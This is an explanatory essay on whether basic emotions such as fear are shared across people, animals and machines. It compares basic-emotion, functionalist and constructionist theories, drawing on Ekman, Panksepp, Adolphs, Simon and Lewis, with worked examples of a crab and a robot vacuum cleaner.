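# Are basic emotions shared across minds? The arguments and the evidence that would test them

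## What it means for two minds to share an emotion

Psychologists, philosophers and anthropologists have long asked whether emotions are universal, that is, whether the state one person calls fear, joy or anger is the same kind of state that someone else has under that name. A wider question is whether a dog, an octopus or a computer program could have that state too. Researchers disagree even about other people, though most people take the answer for granted there. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) surveys eight disciplines, from neuroscience to literary studies, and finds nearly all of them split over whether human emotions are universal in some important sense.

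Suppose two people and a dog are in a kitchen when a firework explodes outside the window. All three jump. A minute later, the dog is trembling under the table. One person has looked out at the street and keeps glancing back at the window, while the other has laughed and gone back to washing the dishes. Were all three afraid?

The jump alone is little evidence of fear, because it is a reflex. Some researchers count a state as an emotion only if it outlasts its trigger and carries over to similar things. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026), someone who has been bitten by a dog is likely to fear other dogs of that type, and after meeting one, stays afraid for a while once it has gone. By that standard, the dog under the table and the person at the window are good candidates for fear and the person at the sink is a poor one, although all three reacted the same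 way in the first half-second.

### The basic terms

A popular undergraduate textbook defines an emotion as an immediate positive or negative response to an event or a thought. The response has three parts: a change in the body (a faster heartbeat, wider pupils), a behaviour (running away, a facial expression) and a feeling, which is only the conscious experience. On this definition, an emotion can occur without a feeling and can influence what a person does without the person noticing.

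A mood is more diffuse than an emotion, lasts longer and has no obvious trigger. *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (The Transmitter, 2025) gives the example of a driver who is angry when another car cuts in, which is an emotion, and a person who is irritable for no apparent reason, which is a mood. The American psychiatric manual of 1980 compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. Even this basic distinction is contested, as one of the American Psychological Association's two current definitions of "mood" is "a short-lived emotional state".

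Researchers commonly describe emotions and moods by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and their arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Distress is as activated as excitement, but unpleasant. Some theorists treat valence and arousal as the axes of a plane and place every emotion on it. Fear and anger are close together on this plane because both are unpleasant and highly activated, so something other than valence and arousal must distinguish them.

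One candidate is appraisal, a mind's evaluation of what a situation means for it. A tiger on the path produces fear, but the same tiger seen from the safety of a safari vehicle may produce excitement. In the kitchen, perhaps the person at the sink took the bang for a firework and the person at the window took it for a gunshot.

We identify a functional state by its causes, its effects on other states and the behaviour it produces, regardless of what it is made of. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs illustrates this with the heart in *What is An Emotion?* (Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, 2019), a dialogue with his fellow neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett. The function of a heart is to pump blood, so an artificial pump that does this is still a heart, though it contains no muscle. Similarly, fear would be any state that a threat causes and that then fixes attention on the threat and prepares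 an escape.

### Five things that could match

Adolphs, in *How should neuroscience study emotions?* (2017), asks researchers to keep several things apart: the emotion state, the feeling of it, the concept of it, the behaviour that expresses it, and the attribution of it to others. One of the experts whom The Transmitter consulted draws some of the same lines in everyday words, between being in a state of fear, feeling afraid, and talking or thinking about fear. If we divide the state into the machinery that produces it and the job it does, and leave attribution with the concept, there are five things that two minds might have in common:

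- the word or concept under which they sort the state;
- the outward expression, in face, voice and posture;
- the bodily and neural mechanism;
- the functional role;
- the feeling.

*Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020), a review of research on humans and animals, lists five parts of human fear: a faster heart, attention that shifts towards the threat, dread, a changed voice and posture, and an urge to freeze or run. These often occur together, which is presumably why everyday speech uses the single word "fear" for all of them. But each has its own use (the faster heart increases the supply of oxygen, for example), and each can operate at least partly without the others.

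Expression and feeling are the easiest to separate. Some neurological disorders make people laugh or cry involuntarily without feeling happy or sad, and healthy people often smile out of politeness. An actor's scream can sound identical to a victim's.

Two minds may also share the mechanism of an emotion without sharing the feeling. There is some evidence that the circuits beneath the cortex that make an animal freeze before a threat are distinct from the cortical circuits that support the conscious experience of fear. If so, a person and a rat could have the same freezing circuit but differ completely in what they feel, assuming the rat feels anything. A treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder that calmed this circuit might therefore fail to reduce the patient's dread.

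A shared mechanism does not guarantee a shared role either. Barrett cites an experiment in which certain neurons in the amygdala, a brain structure popularly known as the "fear centre", fired more when a rat set out to forage or broke off when threatened. The same neurons also fired more in control tasks with no explicit threat or reward, because their activity tracked how fast the rat moved.

Mlodinow gave Adolphs and Barrett an example of the opposite case, in which the role is shared but the machinery differs. A woman sees a threatening figure on a dark street, speeds up, and keeps walking fast for several minutes after the danger has passed. A fruit fly also speeds up when it meets a threatening stimulus and keeps going after the threat has gone. Adolphs holds that both exhibit fear, though the woman's is much richer in information and in its connections to the rest of her mind. Barrett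 answers that neither exhibits fear and that an observer infers it. She makes the same objection about laboratory animals. An animal that stops moving in a new cage may be frightened or may be saving energy, and an observer cannot tell which by measuring its stillness more precisely.

Human patients show that the pieces can come apart within one species. A woman known in the literature as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She did not learn to fear a signal in the way that people and animals normally do after it has come paired with something unpleasant, and she handled snakes and spiders with no sign of fear. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026) presents her as a case in which emotion states, concepts and experiences can be told apart. Someone who compared S.M. with her neighbours on vocabulary alone could easily miss that anything was different. (Philosophers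 go further and imagine two minds that match in every role while their feelings are swapped.)

Researchers disagree about whether all five should be called emotions. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux reserves the word for the feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reports that LeDoux and a co-author call the feeling "the essence of an emotion" and treat what people say about their feelings as the only reliable way to assess them. Kret, Massen and de Waal argue instead, in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (2022), that emotions can exist without feelings and influence behaviour more than people think. Part of this disagreement is about the word "emotion". LeDoux and Adolphs could agree on every observable fact about the dog under the table and still disagree about whether to call it "afraid". The choice of word still matters because readers who see "fear"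 in a paper about mice tend to picture something like their own. *Bridging the Gap* (2022), on translating between human and animal emotion research, recommends that researchers make clear whether they intend that reading.

### Which minds

A claim that minds share an emotion must also specify which minds it covers. The debate that Irish reviews is mostly about all people. A wider claim covers mammals. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that evolution conserved the brain systems behind fear and anger, so the system that frightens a person should exist in other mammals and produce a similar state. Some claims are wider still and cover all animals. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (2026) defines emotions as temporary central states that arise when an animal appraises something important to it, and that change its experience, thinking, behaviour and body together. Researchers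 can test whether a bee meets that definition, at least for behaviour and body, but checking its experience is a separate problem.

These ranges are nested, so one human society without fear would refute the claims for all people, all mammals and all animals. Finding fear in any number of human societies, though, would give us no evidence about whether octopuses feel it.

For the widest range, any possible mind, the claim is conditional, since nobody thinks that every possible mind gets angry. On this claim, having a state that does the job of anger is enough for a mind to have anger, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Researchers have already applied such functional definitions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and these definitions do not require the models to be aware of anything.

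Which minds can share an emotion depends on what a theorist requires them to have in common. People and dogs have similar enough brains that they could plausibly share a mechanism. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, accept that mammals may have strong continuity in their neural systems for emotion, but point out that this is no foundation for understanding the emotions of octopuses, robots or aliens. If an emotion is defined by its functional role, even minds that different can share it. If it is defined by a concept, it may be shared only by people who have learned that concept. Feelings are the hardest to compare across minds. Adolphs and Andler note that a science that begins from feelings has no agreed measure except verbal report, which excludes infants and animals and makes even speakers of different languages hard to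 compare.

### How universal is universal

In a survey that the psychologist Paul Ekman published in 2016, 88 percent of emotion researchers endorsed the statement that there is "compelling evidence for universals in any aspect of emotion". The words "any aspect" make this a weaker consensus than it looks, because researchers with very different views can agree with the statement. One might think that all cultures have pleasant and unpleasant states and nothing else in common, while another believes in six inherited emotions, each with a fixed facial expression.

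Irish argues that scholars on both sides have generally debated without defining "universal". They could mean several things by it. Linguists separate absolute universals, which have no exceptions, from statistical ones, which turn up across populations much more often than chance would predict. In 1997, the psychologists James Russell and José Miguel Fernández-Dols proposed a "minimum universality" for faces, which holds that people across cultures interpret expressions somewhat alike, without implying anything about an inborn signalling system.

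In 2005, the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed the most useful scale, which treats a mental capacity as a tool and grades how universal it is. A capacity is a nonuniversal if different cultures have different tools, and an existential universal if all cultures have the same tool but use it for different purposes. It is a functional universal if all cultures use it for the same purpose but some use it more readily than others, and an accessibility universal if all use it equally readily.

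Anger would be an existential universal if every society had it, even if one used it to collect debts and another to honour the dead. It would be a functional universal if people everywhere directed it at those who wrong them, even if a broken promise were enough to provoke it in one place and it took a blow in another. A report of a people who seldom get angry counts against the highest grade on this scale but may not count against the others. Two psychologists, Kunalan Manokara and Disa Sauter, have applied the scale to existing research on emotion and found different grades for different components. They recommend asking about each component separately, which fits the way the components of fear can occur without one another.

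A universal emotion also need not be innate. *Cultural Universals* (Singh, 2025) defines cultural universals as traits that occur in all known human populations, and its examples include the use of fire. Nobody thinks fire use is innate. Everyone has had to deal with cold, and fire provides warmth. Emotions might be similar. Irish cites researchers who suspect that supposedly inborn emotions are regular partly because of circumstances that every child meets. Finding fear in every society would therefore not show that it is innate, and failing to find an inborn signature for it in the brain would not show that some society lacks it.

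Much of the bad temper in the debate comes from treating these questions as one. The historian Rob Boddice complains that universalists have carried on as if their critics had never written. Irish thinks this is true of some of them, but objects that many critics treat the supposed refutation of Ekman's research programme on recognising expressions as a refutation of every theory of distinct emotions. Even if Ekman's programme has been refuted, that result is about expression, and extending it to mechanism or role requires a further argument.

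### Which emotions, and three views of them

The usual list of basic emotions, associated with Ekman, includes fear, anger, disgust, happiness (or joy), sadness and surprise. Boredom and contentment are usually not on it. But lists of basic emotions disagree, so an emotion's absence from one of them does not show much. Descartes in 1649 counted six primary passions (wonder, love, hate, desire, joy and sadness), but not fear, anger or disgust. Panksepp's seven emotional systems of the mammalian brain include fear and rage but not disgust.

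The lists rest on rival accounts of what makes a state fear. On the basic-emotion view, fear is an inherited program that evolution shaped for dealing with danger, so both people in the kitchen have it and the dog very probably has a version of it. On the functionalist view, fear is any state that plays the functional role of fear, so a fly or a machine could have it even if it shared no parts with a human brain. On the constructionist view, a brain makes each instance of fear by sorting sensations and circumstances under a learned concept, so the dog may feel dreadful without feeling fear.

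## The view that basic emotions are inherited programs

On this view, people inherit mechanisms called affect programs, which work in much the same way in everyone, and a basic emotion is what happens when one of these programs runs. The person at the kitchen window who took the firework for a gunshot may have had to learn what a gunshot sounds like, but she did not have to learn how to be afraid.

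The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who wrote in 1872 that "all the chief expressions exhibited by man are the same throughout the world" (quoted in Irish). The psychologist Silvan Tomkins revived it in 1962. He proposed nine universal emotions, each with an innate program below the cortex that triggers a pattern of motivation, behaviour and bodily change, including a typical facial expression. If Tomkins was right, people everywhere should recognise the same expressions, and the psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard set out to test this. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman recalls that he first believed each culture teaches its members what a facial expression means. He changed his mind after cross-cultural studies, including his own in New Guinea, seemed to show that some expressions are universal.

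### How an affect program runs

The process starts with appraisal, which Ekman thinks comes in two forms. Automatic appraisal is so fast that an emotion can begin before the person is aware of it. Extended appraisal is slow and conscious, as when a patient works out what it means that the doctor wants more tests. Only a few triggers are inherited, perhaps a sudden loss of support or an object rushing at the eyes. People learn the rest, but inheritance biases the learning. Monkeys, for example, learn to fear snakes from very little exposure and are slow to lose the fear.

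Once appraisal has determined which emotion fits the situation, the affect program changes the face, voice, body and readiness to act at the same time. In anger, blood goes to the hands, which would help in a fight, while in fear it goes to the large muscles used for running. Ekman suspects that the body of the patient in the doctor's office may prepare to run, even though she cannot run from the news.

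In the last step, people adjust their expressions to follow display rules, Ekman's term for each culture's rules about who may show which emotion to whom. A guest who finds the soup disgusting swallows it and smiles, but the program is already running by then, so a trace of disgust may still cross the guest's face. Display rules let the theory explain why mourners in two cultures can look very different while having the same emotion. They also make the theory harder to test, because when the predicted expression doesn't appear, a defender can always say that the person masked it.

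### Ekman's criteria

In 1992 Ekman listed nine characteristics of basic emotions. Some are meant to distinguish one emotion from another, and the rest to distinguish emotions from moods and other states. He openly acknowledged that the evidence was uneven.

| Characteristic | The evidence in 1992, as Ekman saw it |
|---|---|
| Distinctive universal signal | Strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust; weaker for surprise and contempt |
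| Presence in other primates | Similar faces for fear and anger, possibly for sadness and happiness, from old and casual observations |
| Distinctive physiology | Separate patterns for anger, fear and disgust, possibly for sadness; no pattern for enjoyment or surprise |
| Universal antecedent events | Similar at an abstract level: losing someone close causes sadness in many cultures, but cultures differ on who counts as close |
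| Coherence among responses | Contradictory findings on whether face and body change together |
| Quick onset | Faces can start to move within milliseconds |
| Brief duration | Usually seconds, on preliminary evidence |
| Automatic appraisal | Inferred from the speed of the response |
| Unbidden occurrence | People experience emotions as happening to them |

Ekman left how an emotion feels off this list because researchers knew too little about how feelings relate to the other characteristics. By 1999 he had included it in a list of eleven markers. *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011), which he wrote with Daniel Cordaro, refers to at least twelve shared characteristics. The paper describes emotional responses as preprogrammed and involuntary, but also shaped by a person's life.

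The list of emotions has changed too. Ekman's 1992 paper concentrates on six and names several other candidates, including shame, embarrassment and awe. His 1999 list has fifteen, including contentment and relief, and the Paul Ekman Group's website now gives seven. Still, van Heijst (2023) finds a consensus among theorists on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

Each name on the list covers a family of states. Anger, for example, includes both annoyance and fury. Ekman and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 angry expressions, all with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. Ekman claims that every instance of a basic emotion has a shared core like this, produced by evolution, and that learning and circumstance supply the variations. Much of the later criticism targets this claim.

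### Panksepp's seven systems

While Ekman began with human faces, Jaak Panksepp began with the brains of rats and other mammals and arrived at a different list: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. The capitals mark these as names of brain systems, which may not match the everyday words. PANIC, for instance, is the system behind the distress of a young animal separated from its mother.

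Much of Panksepp's evidence came from electrical stimulation. A weak current at certain sites below the cortex makes a cat hiss and attack, and at other sites it makes a rat freeze or flee. The current contains no information about any threat, so whatever organises these responses must already be in the animal. Animals also press a lever to switch the current on at SEEKING sites and try to escape it at FEAR sites. Panksepp concluded from this that the circuits produce feelings as well as behaviour.

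This is good evidence for built-in organisation but weaker evidence for feelings, because an animal may try to end a state without feeling dread.

Electrode stimulation can also mislead researchers about behaviour. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Elliot Valenstein and his colleagues found that a current that made a rat eat would often begin to make it drink or gnaw wood after the food was removed. The experiments concerned hunger and thirst rather than emotion, but they give reason not to assume that each stimulation site belongs to a single program.

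### A program that runs other programs

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, argue that such programs evolved because a mind made of many specialised programs needs something to stop them from interfering with one another. For example, a program for sleeping and a program for escaping a lion must not run at the same time. On their account, an emotion is a higher-level program that switches some of the others on, switches others off and adjusts the rest.

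Cosmides and Tooby's main example is a person alone at night who notices signs that someone or something is stalking her. She hears rustling that she would normally ignore. Hunger and pain fade, and she stops thinking about how to charm a potential mate. She sorts the places around her into safe and dangerous, so she sees a tree as somewhere to hide. She searches her memory for different things, such as whether an enemy looked at her furtively the last time they met. Blood leaves her stomach, and her heart speeds up or slows down depending on whether she needs to run or keep still. Cosmides and Tooby list ten kinds of change, and they identify fear with the program that coordinates them all.

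Such a program should also raise many false alarms, because fear that looks irrational in a single case can still be good design. Suppose a tree has a 2 percent chance of hiding a predator. Avoiding the tree is worthwhile if an attack would do more than fifty times as much harm as the detour, which it plainly would.

Like Kret, Massen and de Waal, Cosmides and Tooby do not require an emotion to include a conscious feeling. They also suspect that the everyday word "fear" covers several programs, including the fear of being stalked. Two people who both say they are afraid might then be running different programs, although each would have inherited both.

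### Why almost everyone should have the same programs

The best argument that humans share the same basic emotions comes from genetics and doesn't depend on faces or brain scans. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, start from the fact that a complex mechanism has many parts that depend on one another. Changing the colour of a radiator hose makes no difference to a car, but a radical change to almost any part of the engine will stop it. A complex mechanism in the body takes many genes to build, and sexual reproduction shuffles those genes in every generation.

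A complex inherited program can persist only if nearly everyone carries nearly all of its parts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a fear program works only with all twenty of its genes, and that people inherit these genes independently. If half the population carries each gene, the chance of having all twenty is about one in a million. Someone with the full set would probably not pass it on, because her children would get half their genes from a partner who lacked it. If 99 percent of people carry each gene, about 82 percent have the full set. A complex program can still evolve through small improvements, added one at a time to a design that is already common.

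One objection is that people differ genetically in thousands of ways. Tooby and Cosmides reply that most of this variation is in the proteins and does not affect the design. They compare it to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. The occupants would hardly notice the difference, but termites that eat the wooden house could not eat the other two. On this theory, people's proteins vary so much because the variation makes it harder for parasites to spread from one person to another.

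The argument does allow people to differ in degree. Two people can differ in how easily they get frightened, just as no two stomachs are exactly the same size. The argument also allows the same inheritance to produce different results, as when diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. Buller (2000) similarly points out that shared mental mechanisms can produce cultural differences under different circumstances.

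The argument from complexity shows that if fear is a complex adaptation, nearly all humans have the parts for it. It cannot show that fear is a complex adaptation, which constructionists deny. The argument is also weaker for emotions with simpler programs, and joy may be one of these. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, matches fear with avoiding danger, disgust with poisonous food, and joy with seeking valuable mates, but seeking mates does not easily explain the joy of finishing a crossword. Cosmides and Tooby more plausibly treat joy as a response to unexpected good events, but they concede that these events have little else in common and that the program for joy is correspondingly sparse.

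The argument also weakens with evolutionary distance. Humans and dogs do not interbreed, so the shuffling of genes does not keep their fear programs alike. Whatever they share comes from a common ancestor, and selection has had a long time to alter it in each line. Species can evolve opposite responses to the same thing, as when the smell of excrement disgusts people but attracts dung flies. The argument gives very little reason to expect a similar program in an octopus, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than half a billion years ago. It gives no reason to expect one in a machine or an alien that shares no ancestor with us. Such a mind might still have fear, but we would need some other reason to think so.

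### Does "fear" name one kind of thing?

The philosopher Paul Griffiths accepted that affect programs exist, but argued in *What Emotions Really Are* (1997) that the word "emotion" groups these quick, automatic responses with states of quite different kinds. Envy of a colleague, for example, can last for years and depends on considerable thought. Other so-called emotions are closer to performances that a society teaches its members to treat as involuntary. If Griffiths is right, discoveries about affect programs will not apply to everything else we call an emotion.

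Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, extend this criticism to "fear" and "anger". They accept the constructionists' evidence that no single bodily or neural response occurs in all instances of anger, and that the responses are only loosely coordinated. But they think this refutes only the claim that all anger is basic. Some instances of these emotions still fit Ekman's criteria well, such as fear at a sudden loss of support. They propose to call this "basic fear" and to stop expecting the everyday word "fear" to name a scientific kind.

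They also drop the requirement that every instance have the same core. Ecologists find "tropical rainforest" a useful category, although no single property is essential to a rainforest, because certain mechanisms tend to make a closed canopy, poor soil and many species occur together. Basic fear could be the same sort of category. This protects the program view from many counterexamples, but the view no longer implies that two people who both say "I'm afraid" are in the same kind of state, which is what most people wanted to know.

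The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner revise the view differently, by adding emotions. In their 2020 review, *Semantic Space Theory*, they report that people reliably distinguish at least 27 kinds of experience in response to short videos, 28 emotions in the face and body, and 24 in wordless sounds such as sighs. At least 18 emotions, including contentment, awe and relief, appear both in expressions and in what people report feeling. Ratings of the traditional six emotions capture only about 30 percent of the systematic variation in people's judgments.

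Cowen and Keltner also find a continuous range of blends between clear cases of fear and clear cases of surprise, which conflicts with Ekman's view that the boundaries between his emotion families are not fuzzy. But they agree with him that categories such as fear or awe describe people's responses better than valence and arousal do. Most of this evidence consists of judgments and self-reports, and the face, body and video results come from English speakers in the United States. The evidence shows how finely people can sort emotions, but not whether each of the 27 has its own inherited program.

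### What the view predicts

In its original form, the view predicts that people in every society have each basic emotion, that similar kinds of event provoke it, and that it produces a recognisable expression unless the person masks it. Ekman (1993) says it would have counted against his view if 70 percent or more of one cultural group had judged that a face showed one of these emotions, while a similar share of another group had judged that it showed a different one. He says that nobody has found such a case, but two cultures could disagree a great deal without producing one. The test also concerns single pictures of faces, and in Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro abandon the assumption that an expression must be momentary and facial. Their version predicts agreement about sequences that include the voice and body.

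If an expression is inherited, people who could not have learned it by watching others should still make it. Raising the brows lets in more light, so everyone might learn to do it when something unexpected happens, without inheriting a program for surprise. Ekman remarks that this explanation would be compelling if children born blind never raised their brows in surprise, but in 1992 he knew of no definitive data on whether they do.

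If the argument from genetics is right, no healthy human population has a fear program built on a different plan, although people will vary in how easily it starts. Ekman thinks his account requires each emotion to have its own pattern of brain activity. Scarantino and Griffiths require less, but they too would count it as a negative finding if cases of anger that met many of the criteria had very little in common at the neural level.

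## The view that emotions are functional roles any mind could fill

Functionalists hold that anger is whatever state does the job of anger, so they could accept a finding that cases of anger have very little in common in the brain. Their view also covers minds that the argument from genetics cannot, such as an octopus's or an alien's.

### What alien scientists would find

Adolphs and Andler introduce the view with a story about aliens who land on Earth and try to explain how people and animals behave. The aliens are good scientists, but they have none of our ideas about the mind and no concept of conscious experience. They can explain a reflex by linking a stimulus directly to a response. To explain more complex behaviour, they have to infer internal states from what the animals do. Adolphs and Andler expect one class of these states to correspond roughly to emotions.

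The aliens need to include internal states in their explanation of behaviour because many different things can cause an emotion, and an emotion can cause many different behaviours. Suppose ten kinds of thing frighten an animal and it has ten ways of responding. Without an internal state, the aliens might need a hundred links between stimuli and responses. With one, they need only twenty, ten leading into the state and ten leading out. Adolphs and Andler think this is why behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to do without internal states, could not explain how stimuli lead to responses.

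The aliens might not end up with our list of emotions. Adolphs and Andler suspect that words like "fear" and "anger" divide emotional states badly, and they do not try to specify the function of fear. Their argument therefore supports the claim that other animals have emotions of some kind more strongly than the claim that they have the same emotions we do.

The two also think that a state's function depends on its history. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a dermatologist may be unable to tell a sunburn from a chemical burn that leaves the skin in exactly the same condition, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn. A laboratory rat gains nothing by freezing when it hears a tone, but its state counts as fear because that state protected rats from real dangers in the past. For a robot, the relevant history would be how it was engineered.

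This has the odd consequence that an exact copy of you that came together by accident a moment ago would have no emotions, even if it trembled and said it was afraid. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in a comment on Adolphs and Andler, objects that the aliens went by what animals do now, so they would have no reason to exclude the copy. Adolphs and Andler answer that without a history, nobody could tell a working emotion from a malfunction. Scarantino's version is easier to use for comparing minds, because researchers can observe what a crab's state does today but can only make educated guesses about what it did for the crab's ancestors.

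### Four properties to look for

In 2014, the biologist David Anderson and Adolphs proposed some general properties by which a researcher might recognise an emotion state in an animal very unlike us. Four of them are:

- **Scalability.** The state comes in degrees, and a stronger degree can produce a different behaviour. An animal may hide while a predator is far away and flee when it comes close.
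- **Valence.** This often shows in whether the animal approaches or withdraws.
- **Persistence.** The state outlasts whatever set it off.
- **Generalisation.** Different triggers can produce the same state, and the state then affects how the animal responds to other things.

Adolphs has since listed other properties of emotions, such as priority over other behaviour, and says the properties are not necessary and sufficient conditions. The properties place emotions between reflexes and deliberate plans. A tap on the knee produces one response, while someone planning a holiday can take almost anything into account. Many things can trigger fear, and it can lead to many responses, but both ranges are limited.

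Barrett (2017), in *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, objects that the properties on Adolphs's list are not specific to emotion. Any brain state can persist, and both hunger and the meanings of words have valence. She also points out that angry animals may either approach or withdraw, and that a person can be intensely sad while barely activated.

Adolphs and Andler rely on the four properties in combination. The combination excludes reflexes, but it works less well for hunger, which comes in degrees, is unpleasant, can last for hours and changes how an animal responds to many things. An animal that shows all four properties has a lasting and flexible internal state, but it takes more evidence to establish that this state is an emotion, and still more to establish that it is fear.

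### Why a busy agent would need interruptions

The main reason to expect emotions in very different minds is an argument about design. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, starts from a creature that has several needs but can do only a few things at once. The simplest solution is a queue, in which the creature finishes eating, then looks for water, then sleeps. A queue works if the creature notices each need well before it becomes urgent and can meet them all in a small part of its time. But some needs cannot wait. An antelope that sees a lion while grazing has to run immediately to survive.

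The creature therefore needs what Simon calls an interrupt system, a process that monitors for urgent events while the creature works on its current task and can stop that task. Simon identifies this mechanism with emotion. Loud noises, thirst or a worrying thought can trigger it.

If Simon is right, people should become less emotional about a task as they get better at it, because they need fewer interruptions. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while an experienced one can do both. Other people should also provoke more emotion than most things do, since they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings. Both predictions seem roughly right. Simon admits, though, that his theory probably does not explain the intense emotion some people get from music, when nothing urgent has interrupted them.

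An interrupt alone is hardly an emotion. Simon mentions EPAM, a computer program that simulated rote learning and could interrupt this to attend to a new syllable, but presumably nobody thinks the program was startled. Simon's argument also leaves open why a creature should have fear, anger and sadness rather than a single alarm.

In 1987, the psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird pictured the mind as partly independent processors that exchange two kinds of signal. One kind carries a specific message, such as "there is a dog by the gate." The other is cruder and spreads through the whole system, resetting its priorities without carrying any information about the cause. That would explain how someone can be anxious without knowing why.

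Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed a small number of these global signals, each triggered by a different development in the creature's plans. Happiness occurs when a plan is going well, sadness when a major plan fails, anxiety when something threatens the creature's safety, anger when something blocks a plan, and disgust when the creature meets something it should not eat.

Any agent that makes plans can find them blocked, so there is some reason to expect a state like anger far beyond the mammals. There is less reason to expect disgust, because a robot that never eats has no use for it. The argument may not apply to a mind that could consider everything at once, or that lived in a world without surprises, because such a mind might manage well without interrupts. Even a mind that would benefit from global signals may lack them, just as people lack eyes in the backs of their heads.

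### A person, a crab and a vacuum cleaner

We can test the view by writing down a role for fear and checking which minds fill it. The inputs could be various signs of danger, which produce a negative internal state that puts dealing with the danger ahead of other goals and fades slowly. The outputs could be different kinds of defence, depending on the strength of the state and the circumstances.

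Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stores a number called "danger". A hard knock, or a sudden drop under one wheel, adds 0.4 to the number, which then halves every five minutes. Above 0.3, the robot slows down and keeps close to the wall. Above 0.7, it stops cleaning and returns to its dock. After one knock, it moves slowly along the wall for about two minutes. If a second knock comes a minute after the first, the number reaches about 0.75 and the robot returns to its dock.

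| Part of the role | Person walking home at night | Crab on a beach | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Footsteps, a shadow, the memory of a news story | A gull's shadow, a vibration | A knock, a drop under a wheel |
| Internal changes | Attention goes to the footsteps, and hunger fades for several minutes | To be tested: does the crab ignore food after the gull has left? | The number rises and slowly falls, and cleaning loses its priority |
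| Outputs | Walks faster, crosses the road, phones a friend | Runs, hides or raises its claws | Slows down, keeps to the wall or goes home |

The person clearly fills the role. The crab fills it if its state outlasts the gull, which a biologist could check by offering the crab food at intervals (biologists have run similar tests on several animals). The robot seems to fill it too. Its state has valence if valence only means that the state makes the robot avoid things, though one might object that a number cannot be unpleasant. A competent programmer could write the robot's program in an afternoon, so either fear is much simpler than people imagine or the role leaves something out.

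### How fine should the role be?

We could add to the role that fear makes people imagine what might happen next, worry about an exam a week away and ask their friends for reassurance. If we require all of this, the robot doesn't have fear, but neither does the crab, and probably neither does a human baby. If we keep adding requirements, we will eventually include the memories that make one particular man afraid of dentists, and then no two people ever have the same emotion. We could instead require much less and count any state that makes a thing avoid harm as fear. Fear would then be nearly universal, but only because the definition is so loose that even a bacterium swimming away from a poison meets it.

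Adolphs and Andler would leave the choice of role to scientists, because they think the right role is the one that appears in the best explanation of behaviour. Evidence can sometimes settle the choice. S.M., the woman without an amygdala who handled snakes with no sign of fear, panics when she inhales carbon dioxide and feels that she is suffocating. Adolphs concludes that scientists need a finer concept of fear, which separates fear of outside threats from panic about signals from the body. Such cases help researchers see where one role is really two, but they help less in deciding how much a crab's role can differ from a person's and still be the same role.

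In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005) recommend that we study affective states by starting from a mind's architecture, meaning the kinds of component it has and what each does. Sloman distinguishes three layers. Reactive mechanisms respond to what is happening now, and deliberative mechanisms represent things that have not happened and compare plans. The third layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors and directs the mind's own thinking.

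Each layer makes further emotions possible. A creature with only reactive mechanisms can be startled. To be apprehensive that a bridge might collapse, a creature must be able to represent the collapse before it happens. Only a creature with some control over its thoughts can lose that control, as grieving people do when they cannot keep their minds on anything else.

Ortony, Norman and Revelle also divide minds into levels, but they set a higher standard for fear than the vacuum cleaner met. Their lowest level has only "proto-affect", which concerns the here and now, while even a simple form of fear requires some expectation about the future. The vacuum cleaner adds up recent knocks but forms no expectation of more, so by this standard it is not afraid.

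This is probably the best functionalist answer to the problem of grain, because it turns much of an argument about definitions into an investigation of how particular minds work. We ask which kinds of fear a crab's architecture allows, rather than whether a crab can be afraid. A crab and a person might both be capable of being startled, for example, while only the person can dread something that will happen next week.

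But Sloman also weakens the argument from design by denying that intelligence requires emotions. An intelligent agent may need mechanisms that interrupt and redirect its thinking, and some emotions may be by-products of those mechanisms, as traffic jams are by-products of roads. If so, Simon's argument gives us reason to expect interrupts in other minds, but much less reason to expect emotions such as grief.

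### Lewis's madman and Martian

A role defined narrowly enough to exclude the robot may also exclude some people, because a person's state might not have its usual causes and effects. The philosopher David Lewis raised this difficulty for pain in his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". He imagined a madman who feels pain just as we do, but whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, it makes him think about mathematics, and he has no wish to avoid it. Lewis also imagined a Martian with hydraulics in place of neurons. Pinching the Martian inflates small cavities in its feet, and it behaves just as a person in pain would.

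Lewis thought that a good theory should allow both the madman and the Martian to be in pain. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, explains why neither of the two simplest theories does. The Martian has no pain if pain is simply a certain state of the human nervous system, and the madman has none if it is simply whatever plays the role of pain.

Lewis's solution builds on *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, which defines a mental state as whatever occupies a certain causal role. As Closer To Truth's *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory* explains, the role determines what counts as pain, but the pain itself is the physical state that fills the role, and this state can differ between populations. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that fills the role in people generally, and the Martian is in pain because inflated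 cavities fill it in Martians.

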